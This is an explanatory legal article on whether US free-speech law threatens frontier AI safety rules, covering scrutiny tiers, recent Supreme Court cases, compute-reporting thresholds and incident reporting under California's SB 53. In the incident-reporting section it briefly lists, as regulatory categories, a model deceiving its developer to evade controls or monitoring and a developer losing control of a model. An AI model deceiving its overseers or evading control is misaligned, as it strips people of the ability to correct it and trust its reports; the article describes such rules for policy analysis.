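# Frontier AI safety measures that regulate conduct rather than expression

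## What free-speech law covers and why it matters for AI rules

Frontier AI safety measures are the laws, regulations and orders that governments use to try to prevent severe harm from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of them govern conduct, such as how a company guards its systems or what it pays when someone gets hurt. Some govern expression, such as what a researcher may publish or what a chatbot may say. In the United States, opponents can challenge a rule on expression under the First Amendment to the Constitution, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech. A rule's speech exposure is how likely opponents are to challenge it on these grounds, in court or in politics, and how likely they are to win.

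Free-speech law matters for AI rules mainly in the United States, because many leading developers are headquartered there and American courts presume that any rule singling out speech for its content is unconstitutional. Courts in most other democracies accept limits on expression that are proportionate to a legitimate aim.

### Four technical terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. Legislatures usually identify these companies by how much computation they use in training. Some add a revenue threshold to exempt small firms and universities.

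Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a crude measure of how dangerous a model might be. Legislators still favor it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. Together with the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, they make up a working model. Anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

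Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use. A rule meant to keep dangerous weights out of circulation therefore has to take effect before release, when free-speech law limits regulation most strictly.

### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment limits only government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, it applies to federal, state and local laws, and also to less formal acts such as a public institution's policy or a single prosecution. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens violates no one's First Amendment rights, but if a statute ordered the same refusals, the developer or its users could sue. Someone could also sue if an official coerced a company into suppressing their speech.

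Even when the government acts, a court may first ask whether the rule regulates speech at all. If it regulates only conduct that expresses nothing, it may face no First Amendment test. Judges have several ways to distinguish speech from conduct, but the line is sometimes unclear.

### The three tests

American courts judge most rules by one of three tests. The Supreme Court described all three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a Texas case about pornographic websites.

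Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a speech rule to pass. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. A federal rule that kept "indecent" cable channels off the air between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. failed this test in 2000. The Supreme Court has accepted national security and the protection of children as compelling interests, so rules more often fail because a narrower one was available.

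In 2025 the Supreme Court counted only one free-speech case in which it had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it, a 2010 decision upholding the ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations. A year earlier, the Congressional Research Service had also cited a 2015 ruling on judges' campaign fundraising as a rare success, but the Court left that ruling out because only four of the five justices in the majority had thought strict scrutiny applied. The 2010 decision offers drafters of AI rules some encouragement because it concerned national security, but it also rested on unusual deference to the executive branch's reading of the facts, which a state legislature could hardly expect.

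Intermediate scrutiny, the middle test, requires a rule to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. A city's limit on the volume of music at a park bandshell passes because its purpose is to reduce noise, regardless of what the band plays, and the band can still play. The city need not show that it chose the least restrictive rule possible, but it must be addressing a real problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, a government that restricts speech as a precaution must show that the problem is serious and that the rule will materially help to solve it. This is difficult for frontier AI safety rules because much of the concern is about harms that have not happened yet.

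Every law must pass at least rational-basis review, the easiest test. A law passes if a court can conceive of any reasonable set of facts that would justify it. Suppose health officials close an unsafe building whose tenant sells books. The closure hurts the bookseller, but the officials acted because of the building's condition, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that enforcing a general health rule in this way does not implicate the First Amendment. Rational-basis review also covers laws against a few kinds of speech that the Constitution has never protected, including fraud, defamation and incitement.

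The Texas case shows how much the choice of test can affect the outcome, because three courts applied three different tests to the same law. Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that the state could instead have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and sided with Texas. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law 6–3.

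According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the Court applied a stricter test in 2004 when it found a federal law with a similar aim likely unconstitutional. The 2025 majority attributed the difference to how the two laws were designed. It read the earlier law as a ban that reached adults, while the Texas law gave adults access once they had proved their age. Drafters therefore have some control over which test a court will use.

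### What moves a rule from one test to another

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, which restrict speech because of its topic or message, and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which apply whatever the message. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of AI licensing and research secrecy, illustrates the difference with public service announcements. A state ban on images of cannabis in these announcements is content-based, while a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, even though it may silence more speech. Advertising and other commercial speech gets weaker protection than this scheme suggests.

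Viewpoint-based rules, which favour one side of an argument, fare worst under free-speech law. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who works only by talking, sued. The lower courts treated her therapy as professional conduct that the state could regulate under the most lenient test. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech by viewpoint, and that calling the speech "treatment" did not change this. They sent the case back for more rigorous scrutiny. Similarly, describing a model's answers as "conduct" or "product behaviour" will not protect an AI bill if the rule depends on what the answers say.

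An incidental burden is a limit on speech that follows from a rule aimed at something else. The standard example is the federal ban on destroying draft cards, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1968 against a man who had burned his in protest. The cards proved registration, and the government had reasons unrelated to protest for keeping them intact, so the ban hindered one form of protest only as a side effect. In the Texas case, the Supreme Court relied on this example to justify intermediate scrutiny. Lower courts have sometimes applied the more lenient rational-basis review to such rules, as they did in *Chiles* before the justices reversed them. Calling a burden incidental therefore helps defend a rule but does not settle which test applies.

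The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. A Texas law, for example, required certain websites to check visitors' ages and display health warnings. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* recounts that an appeals court upheld the age checks but found the warnings unconstitutional. Many AI bills also compel some speech, because they include a duty to report or disclose. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a company to state plain facts about its own product.

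### Why timing matters

A prior restraint is a government order or permit system that stops expression before it happens. Under an ordinary penalty, a person can speak first, and the government must then bring a case that the speaker can contest before being punished. Under a permit system, the speaker must wait for an official's decision, even though no judge has found that the words would hurt anyone. If the official refuses or delays, the public does not hear the words and has little means of judging whether the decision was sound.

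England controlled printing in the 16th and 17th centuries through a licensing system, in which the government decided what printers could print and who could sell it. American courts treat that history as a warning. *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, a legal reference page from Justia, quotes the Supreme Court's rule that such systems come to court "bearing a heavy presumption" against their validity. The presumption does not apply to every licence. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments may license businesses and professions for health and safety reasons unrelated to suppressing speech. Much of the argument about approving AI models is about whether releasing one is more like publishing a pamphlet or selling a regulated product.

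Some scholars doubt that timing deserves so much weight. The legal scholar Michael Meyerson, who warned that the doctrine was in danger, reported that many respected commentators thought it a "distinction without a difference". They have a point, because people who fear a large enough fine also stay silent, and a vague law makes them avoid anything that might break it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is one reason courts let people challenge a penalty before it is enforced.

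A rule that applies only after harm occurs can require more proof than a ban. In *Chiles* the Supreme Court contrasted Colorado's ban with malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, so speech that hurts nobody brings no liability. Waiting for harm is a problem for AI safety, though, because a penalty cannot undo the release of a model's weights once a developer has published them.

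### Lawsuits and political resistance

Opposition on free-speech grounds comes in two forms, and they call for different answers.

A challenger can argue that a law is invalid on its face, and if the court agrees, the government may not enforce the invalid provisions against anyone. Judges disfavour such challenges. To strike down a law for reaching too much protected speech, they must find that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. More commonly, the challenger argues that the law is invalid as applied to its own activity. A win then usually protects only that challenger and leaves the law in force for others. In either kind of case, the court may grant a preliminary injunction, which blocks the rule while the case continues. AI changes so fast that a two-year injunction may defeat a rule even if the government eventually wins.

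The other form is political resistance. Opponents can defeat a bill by persuading enough legislators, or one governor, that it amounts to censorship, even if their legal argument is weak. No court then rules on whether they were right. They can also force amendments that no judge would have required.

Legal and political opposition to a bill need not go together. Only one Texas legislator voted against the age-verification law, which was then litigated at three levels of federal court. An AI bill could easily be legally sound and still fail in committee. Resolving the legal concerns therefore addresses only part of the risk that free-speech objections pose to a bill.

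### The measures and their usual sorting

People who write about AI regulation commonly place five kinds of measure on the conduct side:

- compute reporting, under which developers tell a regulator about large training runs
- weight security, meaning duties to guard model weights against theft
- deployment rules, which set conditions on how a developer or customer puts a model to use
- whistleblower protection, which bars employers from punishing staff who report dangers
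- liability, which lets injured people recover damages after harm occurs

They classify three kinds of rules as regulating expression: bans on publishing research or weights, output filtering, which requires a developer to stop its model from producing certain material, and approval before release.

This sorting is a starting hypothesis, and it might fail in some cases. The government compels the words in a compute report, and a liability suit may rest entirely on what a chatbot told someone. Conversely, Mark and Scher argue that weights probably fall outside the First Amendment because they are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas. They also think that a licensing scheme for releases could be constitutional if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, but that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint of the kind that courts almost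 never allow.

Their view deserves some caution. Mark (2025) presents *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise, and it came out before the Supreme Court decided *Chiles*. Mark and Scher themselves advise policymakers to assume a high level of protection, because at the time the Court had never ruled on whether software or the text a language model produces is speech.

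## Deciding whether a rule targets conduct or expression

Courts look at what a rule forbids or requires in the case before them, whatever the legislature calls it. A drafter can predict much of what a court will find by asking six questions about the text. The questions organize the Supreme Court's main cases, but no court uses them as a checklist. A court may still uphold a rule that gets a bad answer to one question, but the drafter should then expect a stricter test or change the wording.

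### 1. Does an act or a message trigger the duty?

Much of the federal ban on material support for terrorist organisations concerns conduct, but the people at risk of prosecution in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) were lawyers, doctors and others who wanted to teach such groups skills such as settling disputes peacefully under international law. The government argued that the ban covered conduct. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and applied strict scrutiny, as it later recounted in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), because these people would have broken the law only by speaking. The government still won, but under a much more demanding test than the one it had argued for.

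The drafter therefore has to identify what triggers the rule for everyone it might reach, not just in the typical case. A ban on "assisting" the training of an unregistered model covers a company that rents out chips, but also a researcher who answers a technical question by email. She could bring the same challenge as the lawyers in *Holder*. A ban on "supplying computing hardware" would not cover her, but it would also leave expert help unregulated.

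### 2. Could an inspector find a breach without reading what a model said?

One way to tell whether a rule targets conduct or expression is to ask whether an official can enforce it without considering what anyone is saying. A warden can enforce a ban on outdoor fires without knowing that the burning object is a flag or why its owner lit it, so the ban avoids strict scrutiny even when it stops a protest. The Supreme Court used this example in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) and returned to it in *Chiles*. Similarly, an official can check whether a company keeps its model weights on an encrypted server without reading anything the model writes, but has to read a chatbot's advice to judge whether it is dangerous.

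A related check is whether a developer can comply with a rule simply by changing what its model says. If so, the rule probably regulates expression. The check comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a challenge to a federal law that banned the video app unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of it. TikTok could not have escaped the law by showing different videos, and the justices took this as confirmation that the law was content-neutral.

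### 3. Does the harm come from an act, or from people learning or being persuaded?

The standard test for a rule that burdens expression only incidentally comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O’Brien* (1968), the draft-card case. In upholding David O'Brien's conviction for burning his card, the Court held that such a rule is valid if it meets four conditions:

1. The rule is within the government's constitutional power.
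2. It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
4. The restriction on expression is no greater than the interest requires.

The third condition usually matters most when a court is deciding whether a rule targets conduct. A draft card proved that its holder had registered, gave the address of his local draft board and reminded him to report a change of address. Burning it defeated those purposes whether or not anyone was watching. The justices contrasted this with a California law that banned displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organised government, which the Court had struck down in 1931. In that case, the state objected to the message itself. The fourth condition is now less strict than its wording suggests, since the Court confirmed in *TikTok* that the government need not choose the least restrictive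 means.

O'Brien also argued that Congress had wanted to silence protesters, and he had some evidence, since a Senate committee had complained of "defiant" destruction of cards by "dissident persons". The U.S. Supreme Court held that its sponsors' motives were not grounds for striking down an otherwise valid statute. That holding gives drafters only limited protection, because under the rule that the justices applied in *TikTok*, a law with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the government adopted it because it disagreed with a message. If a senator calls a compute bill a cure for biased chatbots, challengers can cite the remark as evidence of such a motive.

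Many AI safety rules are hard to classify as targeting either conduct or expression, because the feared harm is an attack but the attacker first learns something from a model. *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) is the usual authority for restricting speech integral to unlawful conduct. In *Chiles*, the majority described this as speech with a close causal connection to a separate unlawful act, and gave the example of promoting the sale of contraband. As the Hoover Institution noted, the majority also cited a friend-of-the-court brief by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, so his account of the exception is a sensible guide to its limits. The exception probably covers knowingly coaching someone through building a bomb, but not explaining the chemistry of explosives to the general public.

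### 4. Does the rule apply before or after release, and who decides?

Whether a rule that applies before release is a prior restraint depends largely on what the official has to decide. The TikTok law took effect without any finding that China had already used the app to collect Americans' data, and it left the President to judge whether a sale was adequate. But that judgment was about whether a foreign adversary still controlled the app, which he could determine without watching any videos. An official who approves a model after reading samples of its answers looks much more like the officials who once licensed printing.

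Justice John Marshall Harlan joined the opinion in *O'Brien* on the understanding that a court could still hear a free-speech claim if an "incidental" restriction entirely prevented a speaker from reaching a significant audience that he had no other lawful way to reach. O'Brien had plenty of other ways to protest, but a company barred from releasing its model at all has fewer alternatives and would cite Harlan's concurrence to challenge the ban.

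### 5. Does the rule make the developer say something?

California required crisis pregnancy clinics to display notices telling patients that the state paid for qualifying abortions. It defended the rule as a regulation of "professional speech", but the Supreme Court rejected that category in 2018. In 1992, the Court had upheld a Pennsylvania law that required doctors to give patients certain information before performing an abortion. Pennsylvania's required disclosures accompanied a medical procedure that the state could regulate, whereas California required its notice whether or not a clinic offered any procedure.

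The majority in *Chiles* restated two situations in which a law compelling or restricting professional speech avoids strict scrutiny: when it requires only factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and when it regulates conduct and affects speech incidentally. A drafter can aim for both by attaching the required statement to a regulated act and asking for facts, such as how many operations the run used. Asking how the model might harm democracy would require an opinion on a contested subject.

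### 6. Does the rule apply generally or single out speakers?

Under *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), health officials may close an unsafe building even if the tenant sells books. A rule about conduct still faces First Amendment scrutiny under *Arcara* if the conduct has an expressive element or if the rule falls disproportionately on people engaged in protected expression.

TikTok and a group of its users relied on the latter. Congress had named the company in the statute, and nobody disputed that it could not complete a sale within the 270 days allowed, so the law effectively banned a platform with 170 million American users. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that it had never set out a clear framework for deciding when a disproportionate burden triggers scrutiny, and it declined to do so here. Instead, it assumed that scrutiny applied and used the intermediate test. Naming one company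 did not require strict scrutiny, because Congress had a reason unrelated to the videos: China could use its leverage over ByteDance to collect users' personal data. The Court upheld the law 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*.

Some of the Court's reasoning favors AI bills. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, and the justices replied that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, even without complete evidence. That deference would help a bill aimed at harms that have not happened yet. The justices also accepted that Congress may address one part of a problem at a time, which answers the complaint that a compute threshold misses smaller dangerous models. Congress also wanted to stop China from covertly manipulating what Americans saw, a motive TikTok called content-based. The Court did not decide which test a law with mixed motives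 must pass, because it found that Congress would have passed this one for the data reason alone. An AI bill therefore needs a record showing that its conduct-based reason would have been enough by itself.

The decision is narrow, though. The justices heard argument on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later. They warned that a law targeting any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. One difference is that no foreign adversary controls a domestic AI company.

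### *Chiles v. Salazar* and the limits of the conduct label

*Chiles* is now the leading case on treating speech as conduct. Colorado argued that its ban on conversion therapy, the attempt to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, regulated treatments. The state said the law mostly governed conduct and reached speech only incidentally, because the ban covered electric shocks as well as talking. Kaley Chiles challenged only the ban's application to her talk therapy.

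Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for eight justices, answered that a court must ask what the law regulates in the case at hand. He relied on *Holder* and on *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state charged Paul Cohen with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket that bore an obscenity about the draft. People often disturb the peace by brawling, but Cohen had only displayed words. Gorsuch reasoned that if Colorado could reclassify counselling as conduct, a government could do the same to teaching or protesting, since those are activities too.

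He also narrowed what counts as an incidental burden, which matters more to drafters than the line about labels. The law must restrict speech only because the speech is integral to unlawful conduct, or restrict expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content. Addressing conduct most of the time is not enough. Colorado's law met neither condition. The changes Chiles's clients wanted to make were legal, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice.

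As a fallback, Colorado asked the Court to infer from history that states have a general power to prohibit substandard care delivered in words. It cited their long practice of licensing doctors, requiring informed consent and allowing malpractice suits. Gorsuch refused to combine these separate traditions into a broader one. He wrote that licensing laws had usually dealt with qualifications and that, judging from the briefs, no state seemed to have adopted a licensing bill for counsellors before 1976. He added that Colorado's theory would probably have let a state ban counsellors from affirming gay clients in the 1950s, when psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder. SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail strict scrutiny in the lower courts.

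Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result because the law took one side of a debate. She wrote that a law that restricted a topic without favouring a side would raise a "different and more difficult question". The Court has sometimes relaxed its test for such laws when it saw no realistic risk that officials were suppressing ideas, as it did for a trademark restriction in 2024. Kagan thought the relaxed test might also apply to rules on what doctors and counsellors tell patients, but she left that for a later case.

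Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have asked what the state was trying to do. If it was regulating medical care that happened to consist of words, she considered the burden on speech incidental and saw no need for heightened scrutiny. She thought it irrational to treat harm by speech differently from harm by scalpel. She also doubted that many laws fell into Kagan's middle category, because every standard of care favors some views over others. A state may surely stop a doctor from encouraging a patient's suicide, or a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, and both rules discriminate by viewpoint. She warned that the ruling might make talk therapy "effectively unregulatable." Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* similarly argued that the decision dramatically shrinks the power to limit what professionals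 say.

*How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes how RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, brought *Chiles* to a federal court's attention three days after the ruling came out. RealPage was already challenging a New York law against software that uses landlords' pricing data to coordinate rents. It argued that its recommendations are advice, that the law is content-based because it concerns rental prices, and that *Chiles* rules out calling the law a regulation of conduct. New York replied that conspiring to restrain trade is illegal, while the conduct Chiles discussed with her clients was not. That reply fits the *Chiles* majority's account of speech integral to unlawful conduct, and it looks like the stronger argument if the state can show that the software's advice serves a conspiracy.

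Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that the law would force it to change editorial decisions in building its model, and that an exception for uses that increase diversity made the law viewpoint-based. Colorado repealed those provisions in May, which left the suit in doubt. NetChoice, a technology industry group, went further and claimed that *Chiles* prevents legislatures from defending limits on AI recommendations as rules about "business conduct". These arguments indicate what challengers will plead, but not yet whether judges will agree. Graves and colleagues reported that RealPage's request for an injunction was still pending as of mid-July 2026, and they thought courts might yet confine *Chiles* to its facts.

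### Two rules, six questions

The table applies the procedure to two rules that a frontier AI bill might contain. Both are meant to prevent catastrophe, but the procedure gives nearly opposite answers for them.

| Question | "Report every training run above 10²⁶ operations" | "The model must refuse requests for pathogen instructions" |
|---|---|---|
| Act or message? | An act: training a model on that scale | A message: a user's request and the model's answer |
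| Can an inspector find a breach without reading outputs? | Yes, from computing logs and hardware records | No. Someone must read conversations, or send test requests and read the replies |
| Where does the harm come from? | From what a powerful system might do before the government knows it exists | From an attack, but only after someone has learned from the model |
| Before or after release, and who decides? | The report blocks nothing and needs no approval | Before the user sees an answer. The developer decides what to block, under threat of a penalty |
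| Must the developer say something? | Yes: facts about its own operations | Only a refusal, unless the rule prescribes a warning |
| General, or singling out speakers? | Covers anyone who trains above the threshold, whatever the model is for | Covers AI models but not a textbook or website with the same text |

The reporting rule regulates conduct, but it is open to challenge because it compels a statement. The exception for commercial speech is an awkward fit, since a confidential filing with a regulator is not advertising. A better defence is that the report accompanies a regulated act. In *O'Brien*, the Court treated a tax law against destroying books and records as an obvious example of a rule that does not abridge speech on its face, and a duty to report a count of operations is fairly similar. A court would probably apply rational-basis review, or intermediate scrutiny if it assumed,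 as in *TikTok*, that the First Amendment applied. The rule would lose much of this protection if a committee added "and describe the social risks the developer foresees".

The refusal rule is content-based on its face. A court would first have to decide whether a model's output is speech, and whose. The closest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on the editorial choices of online platforms. If the output is speech, the court would likely apply strict scrutiny, and the government would plainly have a compelling interest. The rule's wording would be harder to defend, because "pathogen instructions" might cover a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, and a developer facing fines will refuse doubtful requests too.

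Unlike Colorado's law, the refusal rule takes no side in a debate and withholds the same recipe from everyone, so it belongs to the category that Kagan left open. The government's lawyers should argue this, but only two justices signed her opinion, which concerned medical care rather than software.

A legislature could instead make it an offence to knowingly help a person produce a biological weapon. The speech would then be integral to a crime, and *Giboney* would support the rule. But a model answers millions of strangers, and its developer rarely knows what they intend. The offence would rarely apply until investigators had traced an attack to a conversation, so the public would lose the automatic refusal that the original rule was meant to provide.

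### The ink-and-paper objection

This procedure favours rules on how companies make models over rules on what models output. A critic can reply that there is no real difference between the two. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the ink and paper that publications used. If computing power is to a chatbot what ink and paper are to a newspaper, then a burden on training also burdens everything the chatbot would have produced.

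The objection has more support than defenders of compute rules sometimes admit. In *O'Brien*, the Court discussed *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), another press-tax case. The statute in *Grosjean* only imposed a tax on its face, but the Court struck it down because its inevitable effect was to abridge the freedom of the press. *TikTok* adds that laws favouring some speakers over others in the same medium often raise serious First Amendment concerns. A compute threshold, perhaps combined with a revenue test, will in practice reach a handful of companies whose best-known products generate text.

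The best reply is that the rule covers these companies for a reason other than publishing. A tax on publications' ink and paper falls on publishers because they publish. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies whether a model writes essays, designs proteins or steers robots, and training such a model is no more inevitably expressive than destroying a draft card. *Minneapolis Star* also did not rule out treating a speaker differently when "some special characteristic" of the speaker justifies it, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on those words when it let Congress single out TikTok. The special characteristic here would be the danger of very capable models. The government would have to prove that danger, and training compute is only a rough proxy for it.

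The size of the burden also matters. A company that files a report can still train and release whatever it likes, so a court should find it easy to uphold a reporting duty, even under intermediate scrutiny. A heavy tax on each computing operation, or a cap on the size of training runs, would be harder to defend because it would reduce the number of models and what the public could read from them. The argument that the bill targets conduct fails almost completely if the bill exempts scientific models and covers only chatbots, because the legislature would then have singled out the companies that produce text, much as Minnesota singled out the press.

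## Requiring reports to a regulator on compute and incidents

A reporting duty requires a developer to tell a government office about a large training run or an accident. It does not stop anyone from training or releasing a model, and the public usually does not see the report, so opponents have little reason to call it censorship. Free-speech law can still apply, and one federal appeals court has blocked a reporting duty because it forced companies to express opinions.

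### Counting operations

A compute-reporting law needs a number above which developers must report. The 2024 federal proposal and California's 2025 law both use 10²⁶ operations. Developers usually estimate their total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to correct the parameter.

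Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³), or 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is just over the threshold. With 33 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have nothing to report. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it can choose to stay just below the threshold.

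The formula leaves the drafter some questions about what to count. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. If the model above used 50 billion parameters per token, the same run would take about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The formula also misses much of the computing in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, because it omits the computing needed to generate each attempt. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts the computing for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications together with the original run. Otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by stopping the original run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and labeling the remaining training as something else.

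### The federal duty and its end

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI models. According to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure the nation's defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed Commerce Department rule, would have added the reporting requirements to existing regulations on industrial surveys.

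Under the proposal, developers would have notified the bureau every quarter of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any planned for the next six months. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule also covered computing clusters with very fast internal networks that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Reports from cluster owners could therefore have helped officials notice a developer that failed to file.

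The bureau would then have sent follow-up questions. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* lists their topics as development activities, cybersecurity measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Most of this information is factual, but the rule's vulnerability to a free-speech challenge would have depended partly on how officials later worded the questions.

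Some of the opposition was unrelated to speech. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds. The rule was still only a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A new president can end a duty that rests on an executive order, even if the duty would have survived a court challenge.

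Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, relies on voluntary disclosure. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), it covers disclosure of "covered frontier models" before their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing or required preclearance. Because disclosure is voluntary, a developer has no compelled-speech claim unless officials punish it for staying silent.

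California's SB 53 uses the 10²⁶ threshold to define which developers it covers, but unlike Biden's revoked order, it does not require them to report a training run. A state that wanted early notice of large runs would have to pass its own requirement.

### Incident reports to the states

SB 53 does require developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. It defines four kinds:

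- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

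The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. A report to the office includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a failure to report.

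These reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

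Under these definitions, a developer probably has no duty to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt, even though the thieves could misuse the model later. A drafter could close this large gap by removing the injury requirement. That would add almost no risk of a free-speech challenge, because investigators can verify the theft of a file without reading anything the model wrote.

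New York chose a shorter deadline. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The governor could still negotiate changes, so these terms were not necessarily final. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A short deadline gives officials a better chance to respond while an incident is still under way, but the developer will know less about what happened when it reports.

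### When a report becomes an opinion

Confidential factual reports attract little opposition on free-speech grounds because they suppress nothing and do not make a company repeat a government message to its customers. Companies also file comparable reports about their taxes and workplace injuries. But confidentiality does not exempt a report from the First Amendment, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024).

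The case concerned a 2022 law on children's online privacy and safety that required businesses to write a report on each online service, product or feature children were likely to use. The Ninth Circuit listed eight questions the reports had to address where applicable, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce or remove the risks before children could use the feature. NetChoice, a technology industry group, challenged the law before it took effect.

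California argued that the reports were incidental to rules on collecting children's data, and that they stayed confidential after the state received them. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that bundling a provision with rules on conduct did not protect it if its primary effect was to compel speech. On confidentiality, they cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision as recognising that the First Amendment may apply even when the government is the only reader.

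The judges then asked what a business would have to decide to complete the report. California gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material on the subject. To assess that risk, the business must form a view on which material about eating disorders is harmful, and to reduce it, the business must decide what to block. The judges concluded that the state had compelled companies to give opinions on controversial issues and to act as its censors. They applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail, because California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents and children, or relied on existing criminal law.

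This ruling concerned a preliminary injunction and was not a final judgment, but it has kept the requirement out of force. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the same three Ninth Circuit judges lifted much of a later injunction against the law and noted that the report requirement was still blocked, more than three years after the legislature had passed it.

Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, argued that the court's reasoning casts doubt on other laws requiring impact or risk assessments, including AI laws, but the opinion supports a narrower reading. The judges contrasted the reports required by the Code with another California rule, under which businesses handling the data of at least 10 million consumers must disclose "purely factual information", such as how many people asked them to delete their data. They added that a duty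 to measure and disclose certain other risks might not be a problem, because their objection was to reports about children's exposure to disfavoured speech. Goldman may still be right about an AI law that requires developers to assess misinformation or bias, since those assessments would involve the same kind of judgement about content.

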